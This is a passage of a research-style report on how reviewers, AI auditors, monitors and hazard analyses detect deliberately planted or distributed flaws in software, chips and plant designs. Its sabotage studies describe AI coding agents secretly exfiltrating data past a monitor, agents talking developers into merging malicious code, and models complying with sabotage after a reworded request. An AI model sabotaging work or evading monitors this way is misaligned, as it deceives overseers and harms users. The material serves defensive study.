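Researchers measure how often reviewers find flaws by planting some and counting how many are found. A single discovery can't show this rate, even one as notable as the XZ backdoor, which Andres Freund found by investigating a half-second delay. Nearly all planted-flaw experiments use software, and many of the flaws sit within one component. The results are still relevant to distributed flaws, because a reviewer who misses a flaw in one place, with all the code available, is unlikely to do better when the flaw is spread over two places.

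### Auditing whole software projects

In 2026 Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, published a benchmark of nine machine-learning codebases and sabotaged versions of them. Auditors have to identify the sabotaged versions and propose a fix. The best AI model reached an AUROC of 0.77, and the fix it ranked first was correct 42 percent of the time.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that an auditor gives a randomly chosen altered project a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect auditor gets 1. Anyone using the scores must also choose a threshold for raising the alarm. If the scores of altered and honest projects follow bell curves of equal width, an auditor with an AUROC of 0.77 who flags 10 percent of honest projects catches about 41 percent of the altered ones. To catch 90 percent,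 the auditor has to flag 59 percent of the honest ones. The real scores may follow another pattern, but the trade-off would probably still be poor.

Odd but innocent code misled these auditors, who had whole projects to review and so were not hindered by a division into parts. An auditor who sees more of a project also sees more harmless choices that look strange. Likewise, a reviewer with a plant's complete design would have both halves of a distributed flaw, but also every harmless oddity.

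In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) tested eight AI reviewers on 1,062 proposed changes to open-source programs. Each change brought back a security flaw that developers had once fixed, and came with a misleading description. The reviewers could search the rest of the program before they approved or rejected the change, and their instructions did not mention security. The strongest reviewers, which used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, rejected most changes regardless of the description. Weaker reviewers rejected fewer than 35 percent under some descriptions.

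The description of a change affected the verdict even when the code was identical. A reviewer using GLM-5 approved some changes under the description that misled it most, but correctly rejected over 80 percent of those same changes under other descriptions, so it could evidently detect the flaw. The reviewers did better when they could check a claim against the change itself than when the claim concerned something elsewhere. Several repeated the claim that another part of the program provided the missing protection and approved the change without checking, although they had the tools to do so. An engineer who reads that a neighbouring subsystem handles a hazard could make the same mistake.

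Every change in this test contained a flaw, so there is no false-alarm rate, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have scored 100 percent. Melo and colleagues therefore also counted how often a reviewer gave the security flaw as its reason. For one kind of memory error, Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 30 percent of cases and GPT-5.5 in 20 percent. In the other cases, they often described the bug but not what an attacker could do with it. The researchers had removed the easiest changes beforehand, which lowers the scores. They did not test flaws split over several changes.

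### Developers working with a sabotaging agent

*How well can developers detect sabotage from an AI coding agent?*, a newsletter article from Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, describes a Northeastern University study in which most developers missed the sabotage. Each of 107 developers spent five hours building an online shop with one of four AI coding agents, and automated tests checked the work at five stages. The agents had a hidden instruction to send made-up personal data to an outside address. Developers accepted the malicious code in 83 of the 88 sessions without a monitor (94 percent).

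In the other 19 sessions, a cheaper AI model watched the agent and warned the developer when it noticed something wrong. It caught 16 of the 19 attempts, but nine of the 16 developers who saw a correct warning (56 percent) still merged the code. The sabotage succeeded in 12 of the 19 monitored sessions (63 percent), which implies that all three developers who got no warning also accepted it. With so few sessions, the true rate could plausibly be between 40 and 80 percent, a range that is still below the 94 percent in the unmonitored sessions.

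All of these developers could have read the whole program. Of the nine who merged the code despite a warning, six had barely reviewed it. "I'm always used to clicking approve directly," one participant said. Others asked the agent about the suspicious code and accepted its explanation. Experience did not prevent this mistake, since six of the nine had written code for more than three years and four had a background in security. The developers who caught the sabotage started with slightly less trust in coding agents than the rest (3.18 versus 3.56 on a five-point scale). Average trust rose during the session and fell only when the researchers revealed the sabotage.

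Access to more of the design would not have helped a person who wasn't reading it. A warning that pointed to the right place helped some developers, but to give such a warning about a flaw spread across subsystems, the monitor would first have to detect that the parts combine to create a flaw.

The 94 percent figure should not be applied to a formal design review, because these developers were busy building something and had not been asked to look for sabotage. A review board's only task is to examine the design. The study also covered only one application and one kind of attack. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership adds that two of the four models refused explicit instructions to sabotage the program and complied only after the researchers reworded the request, so the result is weak evidence of how often agents do this unprompted.

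### Planted bugs in a chip design

Engineers design chips in code, so researchers can plant flaws in a chip design much as they do in a program. *When a Patch is Not Enough* (Dessouky, Gens and colleagues, 2018) covers 31 security bugs in PULPissimo, an open-source chip design. The researchers planted 21 of them, modeled on real mistakes, and the other ten were already there. They looked for the bugs with commercial verification tools, which try to prove that a design has a stated property. Separately, 54 teams in a public competition searched by simulation and by reading the code.

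The tools found 15 of the 31 bugs, or 48 percent. The test was favourable because the researchers knew where each bug was, yet they managed to write checkable properties for only 17 of them. The tools found all but two of those 17. Most of the difficulty was in stating what the chip must never do, which is also the weak point of formal contracts.

The competing teams found 10 of the 21 planted bugs. Their total of 19 bugs overstates how well they did, since most of the ten older bugs are on the list because participants discovered them.

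Dessouky and colleagues also list how many modules an engineer has to consider to find each bug. These counts fall into two widely separated groups.

| Modules to consider | Bugs | Found by tools | Found by teams | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 25 | 12 | 16 | 2 |
| 24 to 91 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Both methods missed three of the six bugs that involve many modules, compared with two of the other 25. Six bugs are too few for a firm conclusion, and the three that were missed all concern the chip's cryptography, which may have been hard to check for other reasons.

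The three bugs that both methods found involve memory addresses. In two of them, the address ranges of different components overlap, which resembles the earlier example of two settings that must not match. The tools did well here because such bugs typically involve a value outside its documented range, so finding one is like checking a part against its ICD.

No single document is enough to identify one of the missed bugs, an encryption key in unprotected memory. The firmware, the software that configures the chip at startup, determines whether the key's location is protected, so a reviewer with only the hardware description cannot tell whether there is a flaw.

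The tools could not analyze the whole chip at once, though analyzing more of it should help find such bugs. The number of states a tool has to check grows exponentially as engineers add modules, until the computer runs out of memory. Engineers therefore replace some modules with empty boxes, and the tool can miss a flaw that passes through one of them. They end up verifying only selected parts of the chip and have to guess which parts matter. The study dates from 2018, so newer tools may handle larger designs.

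### Flaws that exist only in combination

The experiments that come closest to testing distributed flaws involve skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an AI agent loads for a particular task. Users install skills by different authors, and the agent can carry data from one to another. For example, one skill might back up private files to a shared folder, and another might upload that folder when the user asks for technical support.

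Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, collected 1,520 skills from a public registry. A program labelled each with up to eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the network, and the researchers listed ten combinations of capabilities as risky. Of the skills, 651 had none of these combinations on their own. They form 211,575 pairs, and in 47,075 of them (22 percent) the two skills together had a risky combination. A reviewer who applied the same rules to one skill at a time would have passed all 47,075 pairs.

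The researchers checked 200 of the flagged pairs of skills by hand, with two AI models assisting, and estimated that only about 18 percent were real risks. The program examined the capabilities of both skills but did not work out whether data could pass from one to the other. The researchers checked only flagged pairs, so their results cannot show how many risky pairs the program missed.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether agents would carry out a harmful request with selected skills installed. Compliance depended mainly on the model and was highest with no skills installed. In those cases the pair of skills apparently wasn't needed for the harm, so it would not meet the third condition for a distributed flaw.

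*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* avoided this problem by also running each agent without the full combination. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) took a similar approach with skills. It introduced SCR-Bench, which runs agents in an isolated test environment and records what their skills do. Running skills together exposed harm that was largely absent when they ran alone.

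Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026), in *Scan Before You Install*, used SCR-Bench to test whether a scanner could find such combinations without running them. They assembled 668 risky sets of skills and 657 harmless ones. Their own scanner works in four steps:

1. Fixed rules draw a map of the links between skills, for example where one skill writes a file that another reads.
2. An AI model proposes further links that appear only in the written instructions.
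3. More rules search the map for dangerous paths, such as one that leads from private data to the network.
4. A model checks each path and must quote evidence from the files for every link in it.

The researchers compared it with an AI model that read each whole set without a map, and with SkillsGuard, an existing scanner that either searches for suspicious text or has a model rate the whole set. The last column shows how many false alarms each method would raise, at the same rate, among the 4,950 pairs in a design with 100 parts if practically all of them are harmless.

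| Method | Risky sets found, of 668 | False alarms, of 657 | False alarms in 4,950 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of links, with evidence check | 665 | 9 | 68 |
| Model reads the whole set | 657 | 362 | 2,727 |
| SkillsGuard, model rating, low threshold | 663 | 214 | 1,612 |
| SkillsGuard, model rating, high threshold | 499 | 56 | 422 |
| SkillsGuard, text search | 551 | 71 | 535 |

The model that read everything found 98 percent of the risky sets, nearly as many as the scanner with the map, but it also flagged more than half of the harmless ones. Seeing the whole set was enough to raise suspicion, but to tell risky sets from harmless ones, the reviewer also had to trace how one skill could affect another and show evidence for each step. The false-alarm rates would not carry over exactly to pumps and valves, but engineers could investigate 68 false alarms in a large design and would probably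 give up on 2,700.

In another test, on 267 of the risky sets, the fixed rules alone found 146, or 55 percent, and raised no false alarms. They missed all 117 sets in which the danger comes from confusion over who has authorised an action, but only 4 of the other 150. Adding the model's proposed links raised detection to 99 percent, with false alarms on 7 percent of harmless sets. The evidence check reduced false alarms to 2.4 percent and detection to 95 percent. The fixed rules resemble a check of documented interfaces, which is reliable for the links it covers but misses the rest.

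Gandhi and colleagues also scanned 1,587 skills from popular public repositories, testing each against all the others. They confirmed two dangerous combinations involving four skills. The scanner had flagged none of the four when it examined skills one at a time. When the material the agent read contained an attacker's text, the attacks succeeded in two to seven of 12 runs, depending on the combination and the model. Nobody has a full list of the dangerous combinations in these repositories, so the number the scanner missed is unknown.

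The 99.6 percent detection rate probably overstates how well the scanner would detect deliberate sabotage. The benchmark's risky sets were designed to cause harm in combination, but not to get past this scanner, and Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established how it handles deliberate evasion. They mention Zeng and colleagues, who deliberately spread malicious functions over several skills. Zeng's group had not released its examples, so the scanner has not been tested on them.

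### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have planted a distributed flaw in a physical engineering design and counted how many reviewers found it. The chip study comes closest, but most of its bugs involve only a few modules, and the whole chip exists as code that a computer can search. Reviewers of a plant design also have to infer physical effects such as heat and vibration from drawings and calculations.

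Such an experiment could use a fictional plant with about ten subsystems, a full set of drawings and ICDs, and a simulation that the reviewers do not see. Two of the subsystems would each have a setting with two permitted values, A and B, and the plant would be unsafe whenever the settings match. This gives four versions of the plant:

| | Second setting A | Second setting B |
|---|---|---|
| **First setting A** | unsafe | safe |
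| **First setting B** | safe | unsafe |

If the organisers use the four versions equally often, each value appears as often in safe plants as in unsafe ones. A reviewer who sees only one of the two subsystems should then get an AUROC of 0.5, however skilled they are. A higher score would mean that the documents contain an unintended clue, which the organisers would have to remove. The simulation would confirm beforehand that only the intended versions are dangerous.

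The organisers would assign reviewers at random to one of three conditions, with the same total number of hours in each:

- Each reviewer sees one subsystem and its ICDs.
- A team sees the complete design.
- A team sees the complete design and a list of the plant's hazards, written by someone who does not know about the flaw.

The difference between the first two conditions would show how much it helps to see the whole. The third would show how much it helps to know what to look for; not knowing this was the main obstacle in the chip study. A team would get credit only if it named both settings and the hazard they create, so objecting to everything would earn nothing. Some plants should also contain an ordinary defect in one part, because a team that misses that too may just be careless. Others should contain unusual but legitimate features, to measure false alarms. The teams could consist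 of engineers, AI systems or both.

About 40 reviews of unsafe plants in each condition would give an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 20 percent from one of 50 percent. An equal number of reviews of safe plants would bring the total to 240. If each review took 20 hours, the experiment would need 4,800 hours of reviewers' time, less than a tenth of what FAA staff spent on the redesigned MCAS. Preparing the plants might take more work. A team can look for a given flaw only once, because afterwards it knows which settings to compare, so the organisers would need either 240 teams or several different plants.

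The organisers should also repeat the experiment with a hazard that adds up across parts, such as the two delays. Reviewers can more easily suspect this kind of hazard when they see only one part. The organisers could publish the detection and false-alarm rates and keep the flawed designs private.

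## Hazard analyses that cut across subsystem boundaries

The engineers in the chip study often struggled to state what the chip must never do, which is where hazard analysis begins. Analysts list the harms that the whole system must avoid, then search the design for ways those harms could occur. Depending on the method, they trace links between subsystems through commands, locations, wires or data.

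When the designer may be hostile, a hazard analysis method must be able to find a flaw whose parts each have an innocent explanation. The method is also less useful if it relies on drawings or models the designer supplied.

### STPA on a small cooling loop

Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. Analysts look for commands that could be dangerous in some situation, even if nothing has broken.

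Suppose a pump circulates water past some electronic equipment and through a valve. A sensor after the equipment measures the water's temperature. When the water is cool, the pump controller saves power by slowing the pump to 30 percent of its full flow. The valve controller closes the valve when the flow falls below 40 percent, because low flow may mean that a pipe has burst. Leveson and Thomas divide the hazard analysis into four steps.

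1. **Losses and hazards.** The owners decide which losses they cannot accept, here injury and damage to the equipment. The analysts then list the states of the whole system that could lead to those losses. In this case, they are that the equipment gets hotter than 60 °C and that water escapes from the loop. A hazard should not mention a particular component, and a system rarely needs more than seven to ten.
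2. **Control structure.** The analysts draw a diagram of who or what can give commands, and what information comes back. An operator supervises the two controllers, which command the pump and the valve and receive readings of temperature and flow.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analysts ask in which situations it could lead to a hazard. There are four ways in which a command can be unsafe.
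4. **Causal scenarios.** The analysts work backwards from each unsafe command to find what could cause it. They also ask how a correct command could fail to have its intended effect.

The third step might give these results for the command to close the valve.

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The valve stays open after a pipe bursts |
| The controller gives it | The valve closes while the equipment is producing heat |
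| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The valve closes after a shutdown, before the equipment has cooled |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The valve is still closed when the equipment starts again |

Suppose the analysts ask why the valve would close while the equipment is producing heat. The valve controller closes it when flow is low, and the flow is low because the pump has slowed down. They then ask why the pump would stay slow as the equipment warms up. With the valve closed, the water stands still, so the sensor keeps measuring cool water in the pipe while the equipment overheats. The two controllers together create the hazard, and a different flow setting in either one would remove it. An ordinary test would probably find this particular flaw too.

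Leveson and Thomas describe a similar scenario for an aircraft's automatic brakes. While the anti-skid function is operating, the measured wheel speed can briefly drop to zero. The brake controller could then treat the aircraft as stopped and fail to brake. The reading is correct but misleading, like the temperature reading in the cooling loop.

STPA can find a flaw whose parts have honest explanations, because the analysts don't have to decide whether a feature is reasonable. They assume worst-case conditions and count a command as dangerous even if a safeguard exists. The number of questions also grows more slowly than the number of pairs of parts. A plant with 500 commands would need 2,000 questions in the third step, compared with the 495,000 pairs of features in the earlier example of 100 parts. But each question can have many answers, because a command may be safe in one situation and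 dangerous in another. Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe command provably complete, meaning that every unsafe command belongs to one of them, but analysts can still miss the situation that makes a command unsafe.

Analysts can complete the first three steps without the designer's drawings. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting before a detailed design exists, by working out what each controller has to do to prevent the hazards. The fourth step needs details such as the 30 and 40 percent settings, which the designer supplies and reviewers can check by measuring the finished equipment.

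Leveson and Thomas say that a control structure also typically leaves out some physical relationships, such as how close components are or how a fire might spread. In the earlier example, two machines shake a floor when they run at the same speed. An analyst using a control structure could miss this interaction because neither machine gives the other any commands.

### STPA-Sec starts from the loss

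According to *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (Yu et al., 2021), most security analysis methods start from a list of threats, such as known attackers or points of entry. These methods work well against familiar attacks but may miss new ones. STPA-Sec, which Young and Leveson introduced in 2013, instead starts from possible losses and looks for system weaknesses that could lead to them.

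The steps are otherwise the same as in STPA. Leveson and Thomas also ask how an adversary could bring about each cause in the causal scenarios. For the cooling loop, analysts would ask how somebody could falsify the flow reading or block a command to the valve.

Reviewers who suspect the designer can skip this question, because the designer could have built in any of these causes without attacking anything. They can instead require the design to rule out the dangerous state. In the cooling loop, an independent switch could cut power to the equipment whenever the valve closes. This would prevent overheating whether the settings were a mistake or sabotage, provided someone other than the designer designs the switch and the equipment can safely hold the remaining heat.

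Yu et al. found that STPA-Sec pays too little attention to confidential data and gives little guidance on identifying deliberate causes. They also criticise it for examining a command such as "increase the water flow" but not the channel that carries it. For physical hazards, that criticism seems overstated, because the 2018 handbook includes a scenario in which an adversary blocks a brake command. The lack of guidance on deliberate causes is a bigger problem, because analysts must rely on their own imagination to identify them.

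*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, describes a wargame that tested how well analysts anticipate an adversary. In the game, an AI agent directs drones that guard a base, so one person can supervise all of them. A blue team used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose defences, while a red team used a modified version to plan attacks. The red team did not know how the system worked inside.

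Both teams identified the same four losses, but the blue team listed injury or death first and the red team listed the loss of sensitive information first. Their lists of hazards were also similar, but the blue team missed the possibility that a drone becomes uncontrollable.

The red team proposed 21 attacks. Of these 21, 20 were relevant to the real system, 11 (52 percent) were ones the blue team had not anticipated, and 10 (48 percent) were at least partly successful. One successful attack exploited a sensible feature of the drones, which leave their planned route to investigate anything ambiguous. The red team created ambiguous signals to draw a drone away from the real threat, and the blue team had no defence against this.

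Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec helps defenders anticipate attacks. The wargame supports this only weakly, because no team defended the same system with another method. It also seems to have been partly a paper exercise, since the researchers said they couldn't judge one of the attacks without practical testing. The wargame is clearer evidence that a team using STPA-Sec can miss attacks. Even with the whole control structure in front of them, the blue team's members failed to anticipate about half of the attacks another team thought of. An organisation that uses STPA-Sec should therefore have a second team work separately and compare the results.

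The red team's work also suggests a way to depend less on the designer. The team worked out five responsibilities that any such system must fulfil, such as planning the mission and avoiding obstacles, and the blue team's system had all five. Reviewers of a plant could likewise draw a control structure from the plant's purpose before they see the designer's version, and then ask about each difference. However, a designer knows more than this red team did, so the success rate of the attacks is weak evidence about sabotage from inside.

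### STPA compared with failure-based methods

Engineers have long used two other methods. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they go through the components and ask how each could fail and what would follow. In fault tree analysis (FTA), they start from an accident and work back to the combinations of events, usually failures, that could cause it. Both methods are poorly suited to finding a distributed flaw, because its parts all work as specified.

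Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They are promoting their own method, and independent results are less favourable.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students derive safety requirements for the software in train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision avoidance system. Each of three groups of seven used the same three safety analysis methods, each on a different system.

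| | STPA | FMEA | FTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements reported | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Types of requirement covered | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Average time | 116 min | 94 min | 88 min |

The shares in the first row add up to 100 percent because Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided each method's count by the total for all three. The shares show which method produced the most requirements, but not how many hazards all three missed. STPA took longest, but on these averages it still produced about 10 percent more requirements per hour than FMEA and 45 percent more than FTA. Each average is based on only three group reports by students with little experience of safety analysis, so STPA's advantage over FMEA in particular may not hold for professionals.

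*Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Koivisto, 2025) applied STPA to a cooling system at the Loviisa nuclear power plant in Finland that adds water to a spent fuel pool if the normal cooling fails. An existing FMEA covered 27 components and 40 ways they could fail, and STPA found all 40. It also described possible operator errors in more detail than the existing risk model, which included only four. Koivisto nevertheless concluded that STPA offered "little benefit compared to the added analysis time".

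One reason may be that people operate this system by hand, so it has few automatic functions that could interact badly. STPA still identified a scenario that depends on two features. Someone has to release any air in the pump's feed pipe through a valve, but nobody can reach that valve during a severe accident, so air left in the pipe would destroy the pump.

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, found that the two methods gave similar results on a car's forward collision avoidance system. The system consists largely of sensors and software, so a lack of automation can't explain the similarity. But their FMEA considered interface errors and timing as well as broken components, which would have brought it closer to STPA. They note that FMEA still examines only one cause at a time, a serious limitation when a hazard needs two. *A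 comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* preferred STPA to functional hazard analysis, a third older method, which looks at how a system's functions could go wrong.

Koivisto also raises two objections to STPA. The number of scenarios depends heavily on the analyst, who may describe ten similar causes as ten scenarios or as one. STPA also has no built-in way to rank the scenarios, and even this fairly simple system produced many. An FMEA is finished when the analyst reaches the end of the parts list, while an STPA analyst can always think of another situation. A team that runs out of time may have checked only the obvious scenarios and so missed a deliberate flaw.

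Analysts can reduce the problem by working through the most serious losses first. The control diagram is also useful before anyone has written a scenario. Nuclear experts who discussed Koivisto's analysis considered the diagram its most valuable part, and Koivisto notes that dangerous interactions are often visible there. But Koivisto drew the diagram from existing documents and expert judgement, so it would have repeated any omission the experts did not notice.

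### Zones, particular risks and common modes

Aircraft manufacturers have methods for analysing the physical relationships that a control structure omits. SAE International, a standards organisation, describes three of these methods in ARP4761A, its guidelines for assessing the safety of civil aircraft.

In a zonal safety analysis, engineers divide the aircraft into physical zones, such as wheel wells and equipment bays, and examine everything in each zone together, regardless of subsystem. They check whether a leaking pipe could wet a connector, whether a hot duct runs too close to a cable, and whether a mechanic could damage one item while replacing another. The analysis looks for faults like the inadequate wiring separation that Boeing found in the 737 MAX's trim system after the crashes.

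A zonal analysis could find the hazard in the earlier example of a device that sits above its power supply and heats it. Each part has a legitimate reason for its position, but an inspector can detect the heating by measuring temperature, without knowing those reasons. If 100 parts are spread evenly over ten zones, there are 450 pairs to check within zones, compared with 4,950 in the whole design.

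Unlike the random groups described earlier, zones don't have to be kept secret from the designer when a hazard depends on two parts being close together, because moving the parts into different zones will usually remove the hazard. Inspectors have to check separately for parts that are close together but on opposite sides of a zone boundary.

Engineers can do some of a zonal analysis from drawings, but they can also inspect the finished aircraft. Zonal analysis therefore depends less on what the designer has written down than any other method in this section. It will not find a flaw that depends on timing or software settings, because inspecting a compartment does not reveal these.

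A particular risks analysis starts with an event that could affect several systems at once, such as a fire, a burst tyre or fragments from a broken engine. Engineers trace the event through everything in its path. If two designers each chose the shortest route for a cable and both cables cross the fragments' path, the analysis should show that one event can cut both. Because the analysis works from a list of known events, it would miss a trigger that is not on the list, such as an unusual but permitted sequence of commands.

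In a common mode analysis, engineers examine failures that the safety case treats as independent and look for anything the parts share, such as power supplies, software, manufacturing, maintenance or design errors. This analysis should have shown that both of Ariane 5's inertial units ran the same software. It should also have revealed the problem in the aircraft whose batteries powered the system meant to clear smoke from those same batteries.

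If one AI system designs everything, it is a common mode. Engineers could no longer treat errors in the main pump and its backup as independent just because the pumps have different designs. They would have to assign one pump to an independent designer or show in another way that no single cause could disable both.

Common mode analysis is less suited than zonal analysis to finding distributed flaws, because it normally starts from failures. It also relies on a list of supposedly independent events. If the designer wrote that list, a reviewer has to check whether it leaves any events out.

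### Sneak circuits

Sneak circuit analysis searches for unintended electrical paths without assuming that any component is broken. Current following such a path can turn something on or prevent it from turning on.

For example, suppose one switch controls power to a pump and another controls power to a valve. An engineer connects a warning light to both circuits so that it comes on when either has power. If nothing blocks current from flowing backwards, turning on the first switch will start the pump and also send current through the light's wiring to the valve.

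Reviewers of the separate circuits would see a pump, a valve and a light, each with a correct connection to its supply. Sneak circuit analysts instead follow the wiring through all of them:

1. They collect detailed wiring data, including the connectors and cables between separately designed boxes.
2. They redraw the wiring as simple networks that show how current can get from each supply to ground.
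3. They look for a few basic patterns. One is shaped like the letter H, with a crossbar through which current can flow in either direction, as in the warning light example.
4. For each pattern, they ask what happens in different combinations of switch positions, including those that occur only briefly.

The number of combinations doubles with each added switch, so ten switches have 1,024 combinations and 20 have more than a million. The patterns save work because analysts need to look closely only at networks where an unintended path is possible.

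The method can find a flaw even if it has an innocent explanation, because the path exists regardless of why someone added a wire. But analysts must include every connection that acts as a switch, such as each prong of the Mercury-Redstone plug.

The method depends heavily on the wiring data. Drawings can be wrong even without a hostile designer, as in the Mars Polar Lander test. Reviewers can reduce this dependence by measuring which terminals of the finished equipment are connected. An unrecorded wire would then show up as a difference from the drawings. The analysis also follows only current, so it doesn't cover heat, vibration or the flow of water.

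### Following data across a chip

Chip companies often buy blocks of a design from other firms and combine them. The buyer knows what a block is supposed to do but may have no trusted copy to compare it with. A supplier could add a hidden function, known as a hardware Trojan. Information-flow verification looks for such functions by following sensitive data through the circuit, across the boundaries between blocks.

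Nahiyan, Sadi and colleagues (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification*, adapted software that chip makers already use to find manufacturing defects. That software works out which inputs would make a defect visible, such as a wire stuck at 0. The researchers used it to track an encryption key:

1. They tell the software that a wire carrying one bit of the key is stuck at 0, and then that it is stuck at 1.
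2. The software searches for inputs that make each fault visible at a register, a small storage cell inside the chip, or at an output. If it succeeds for both faults, the key bit can influence that place.
3. They repeat the search from the registers the key has reached, until they arrive at the chip's outputs or the software finds no further path.
4. They compare the result with where the key is allowed to go. A register is suspicious if the key reaches it but it plays no part in producing the encrypted message. A path to the correct output is suspicious if it is much shorter than the normal encryption path.

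The software can set registers directly during the search, so it doesn't first have to find the rare sequence of events that would trigger the Trojan. Like STPA-Sec, the method starts with what needs protection and doesn't require a guess about the attack. A similar search run backward shows what can influence a protected register.

The researchers report that they identified the Trojans in benchmarks from Trust-Hub, a public collection. They used 18 benchmarks in all. Their results for leaked keys cover twelve altered versions of blocks that use AES, RSA, DES and PRESENT, four standard encryption algorithms. In most of the AES versions, the key could reach 42 places, and the detection method flagged 16 of them as malicious. The slowest search took about six minutes. In two versions, the key leaked through the power consumption of one register, which the method flagged because the key reached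 it.

For each path it finds, the software reports inputs that send the key along it, so someone else can confirm the leak by simulation. Failing to find a path is weaker evidence that none exists. The leak results come from single encryption blocks, each containing a complete Trojan, so they do not show whether the method can find a flaw spread over several blocks or how long the search would take on a whole chip.

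In principle, the method should work across blocks, because the key's path is the same whether it crosses one boundary or ten. It should also work even if every connection has an honest explanation. After the Juniper case, Checkoway and colleagues proposed tracing random numbers on the same principle. But someone has to write the rules about where data may go, and *Design for Assurance* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) says that the quality of those rules has a dominant influence on the result. It adds that the approach works well for leaked secrets and overwritten memory but may miss a Trojan that only stops the chip from working. That kind of Trojan could be the more dangerous one in a chip that controls a cooling pump.

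The analysis uses the supplier's design, but it depends on the supplier less than a diagram or an ICD does, because the software reads the list of gates and connections from which the chip will be made. A supplier can leave a connection out of an ICD and still build it, but a connection missing from this list will also be missing from the chip, as long as the factory follows the list. Nahiyan and colleagues do not cover alterations at the factory, and they assume that the design software and the company combining the blocks are trustworthy. If one AI system supplied the blocks, combined them and ran the checks, those assumptions would no longer hold, so someone else would have to write the rules and run the analysis on the final design.

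## Whole-system simulation and digital twins

Analysts who trace commands, current or data through a design still have to think of the situation in which a link becomes dangerous. By simulating the whole system, engineers can test thousands of situations without first suspecting any of them. They need a limit to check, such as a maximum temperature, and models that behave like the real parts. A hostile designer can hide a flaw in behavior the models leave out or in situations the engineers don't simulate.

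### Running the parts together

Pump engineers and software engineers use different simulation programs, and one team's models usually can't run in the other's software. In co-simulation, engineers link the programs so that they exchange values as they run. *Co-simulation* (Gomes, Thule and colleagues, 2017) describes each linked model as a black box that represents one subsystem and comes from the team responsible for it, so suppliers can take part without revealing how their products work. By 2017 researchers had applied the method to cars, power grids, ships and robots, but the average published case linked only two simulators, far fewer than a plant would need.

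A program called the orchestrator coordinates the models. According to *An Empirical Survey on Co-simulation* (2019), it computes each model's inputs from the other models' outputs, lets the models run for a short interval of simulated time, and repeats. Models of software often exchange events instead, such as commands or alarms.

Once some of the parts exist, engineers can use them in place of their models. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, a real valve controller might receive its flow readings from a computer that simulates the pipes. The simulation must then run in real time, which Gomes and colleagues count among the main challenges. If the computer takes 1.3 seconds to calculate one second of flow, the controller will react to old readings. An integrated test rig connects many real subsystems on the ground, such as the pump, the pipes and both controllers, perhaps with an electric heater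 in place of the equipment they cool.

A digital twin is a computer model of a particular physical system, kept up to date with data from that system. A design simulation describes any plant built from the drawings, but the twin of a ten-year-old plant also includes changes such as a worn pump or a replacement valve. Engineers can test a change on the twin before making it in the plant, or compare the twin's predictions with the plant's readings.

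### One run of the cooling loop

The cooling loop from the hazard analysis shows how a simulation run can expose a distributed flaw. Its pump slows to 30 percent of full flow when the water is cool, and its valve closes when the flow falls below 40 percent. The equipment must stay below 60 °C. In this example, we assume the equipment gives off 2.25 kW of heat, 45 kJ warms it by 1 °C, and the models exchange values once a second.

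1. At the start, the pump runs at full flow, the equipment is at 30 °C, and the water at the sensor is at 18 °C. The pump controller treats anything below 20 °C as cool, so it orders 30 percent.
2. The orchestrator passes this command to the pump model. One second later the flow is 30 percent.
3. The valve controller receives the new flow, which is below its threshold, and closes the valve. After two seconds the flow is zero.
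4. The water now stands still, so the sensor keeps reading 18 °C and the pump controller has no reason to change its command.
5. The equipment model receives no cooling and warms by 2.25 / 45 = 0.05 °C each second.
6. After 603 seconds the equipment is at 60.05 °C. A monitoring program, which compares the temperature with the limit after every step, stops the run and saves the record.

The engineer who ran this simulation did not have to suspect the two controllers or know that they affect each other. To check whether the hazard requires both features, the engineer could run the simulation twice more, once with only the valve's threshold lowered to 25 percent and once with only the pump's slow setting raised to 50 percent. If the equipment stays cool both times, neither feature causes the hazard without the other.

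The faults behind some of the documented accidents look easy to find this way. The overflow that destroyed Ariane 5 did not depend on rare conditions, so running the real inertial unit against a simulation of the new trajectory should have revealed it on the ground. A rig that pulled out the Mercury-Redstone plug as slowly as the heavier rocket did, with the rocket's ground connection removed, should have closed the relay. Either test would have needed only the correct operating conditions and a record of what happened.

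### Searching for a violation

Most runs of a reasonable design end well within its limits, so testing random situations may take a long time to find a violation. Search-based testing uses the result of each run to choose the next. If the equipment peaks at 52 °C in one run and at 35 °C in another, the search keeps the first situation, tries slight variations of it, and continues from whichever gets hottest.

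Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, used simulation to test two versions of a self-driving system from IEE, a company in Luxembourg. The system has four features, which keep a safe distance from the car ahead, obey traffic signs, brake for pedestrians, and brake for other obstacles. These features can send opposite commands to the same brake, so another component decides which command to follow. The two versions use different sets of rules for that component, both written by IEE's engineers to resolve the conflicts they knew about.

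Each simulated test set the starting positions and speeds of the car, a car ahead and a pedestrian, as well as the position of a traffic sign and the thickness of the fog. A test revealed an interaction failure only if the complete system broke a safety requirement that the feature responsible for it met when run alone in the same situation. The researchers compared three ways of guiding the search, running each 20 times on each system for up to 12 hours per run. The table gives the average number of interaction failures found.

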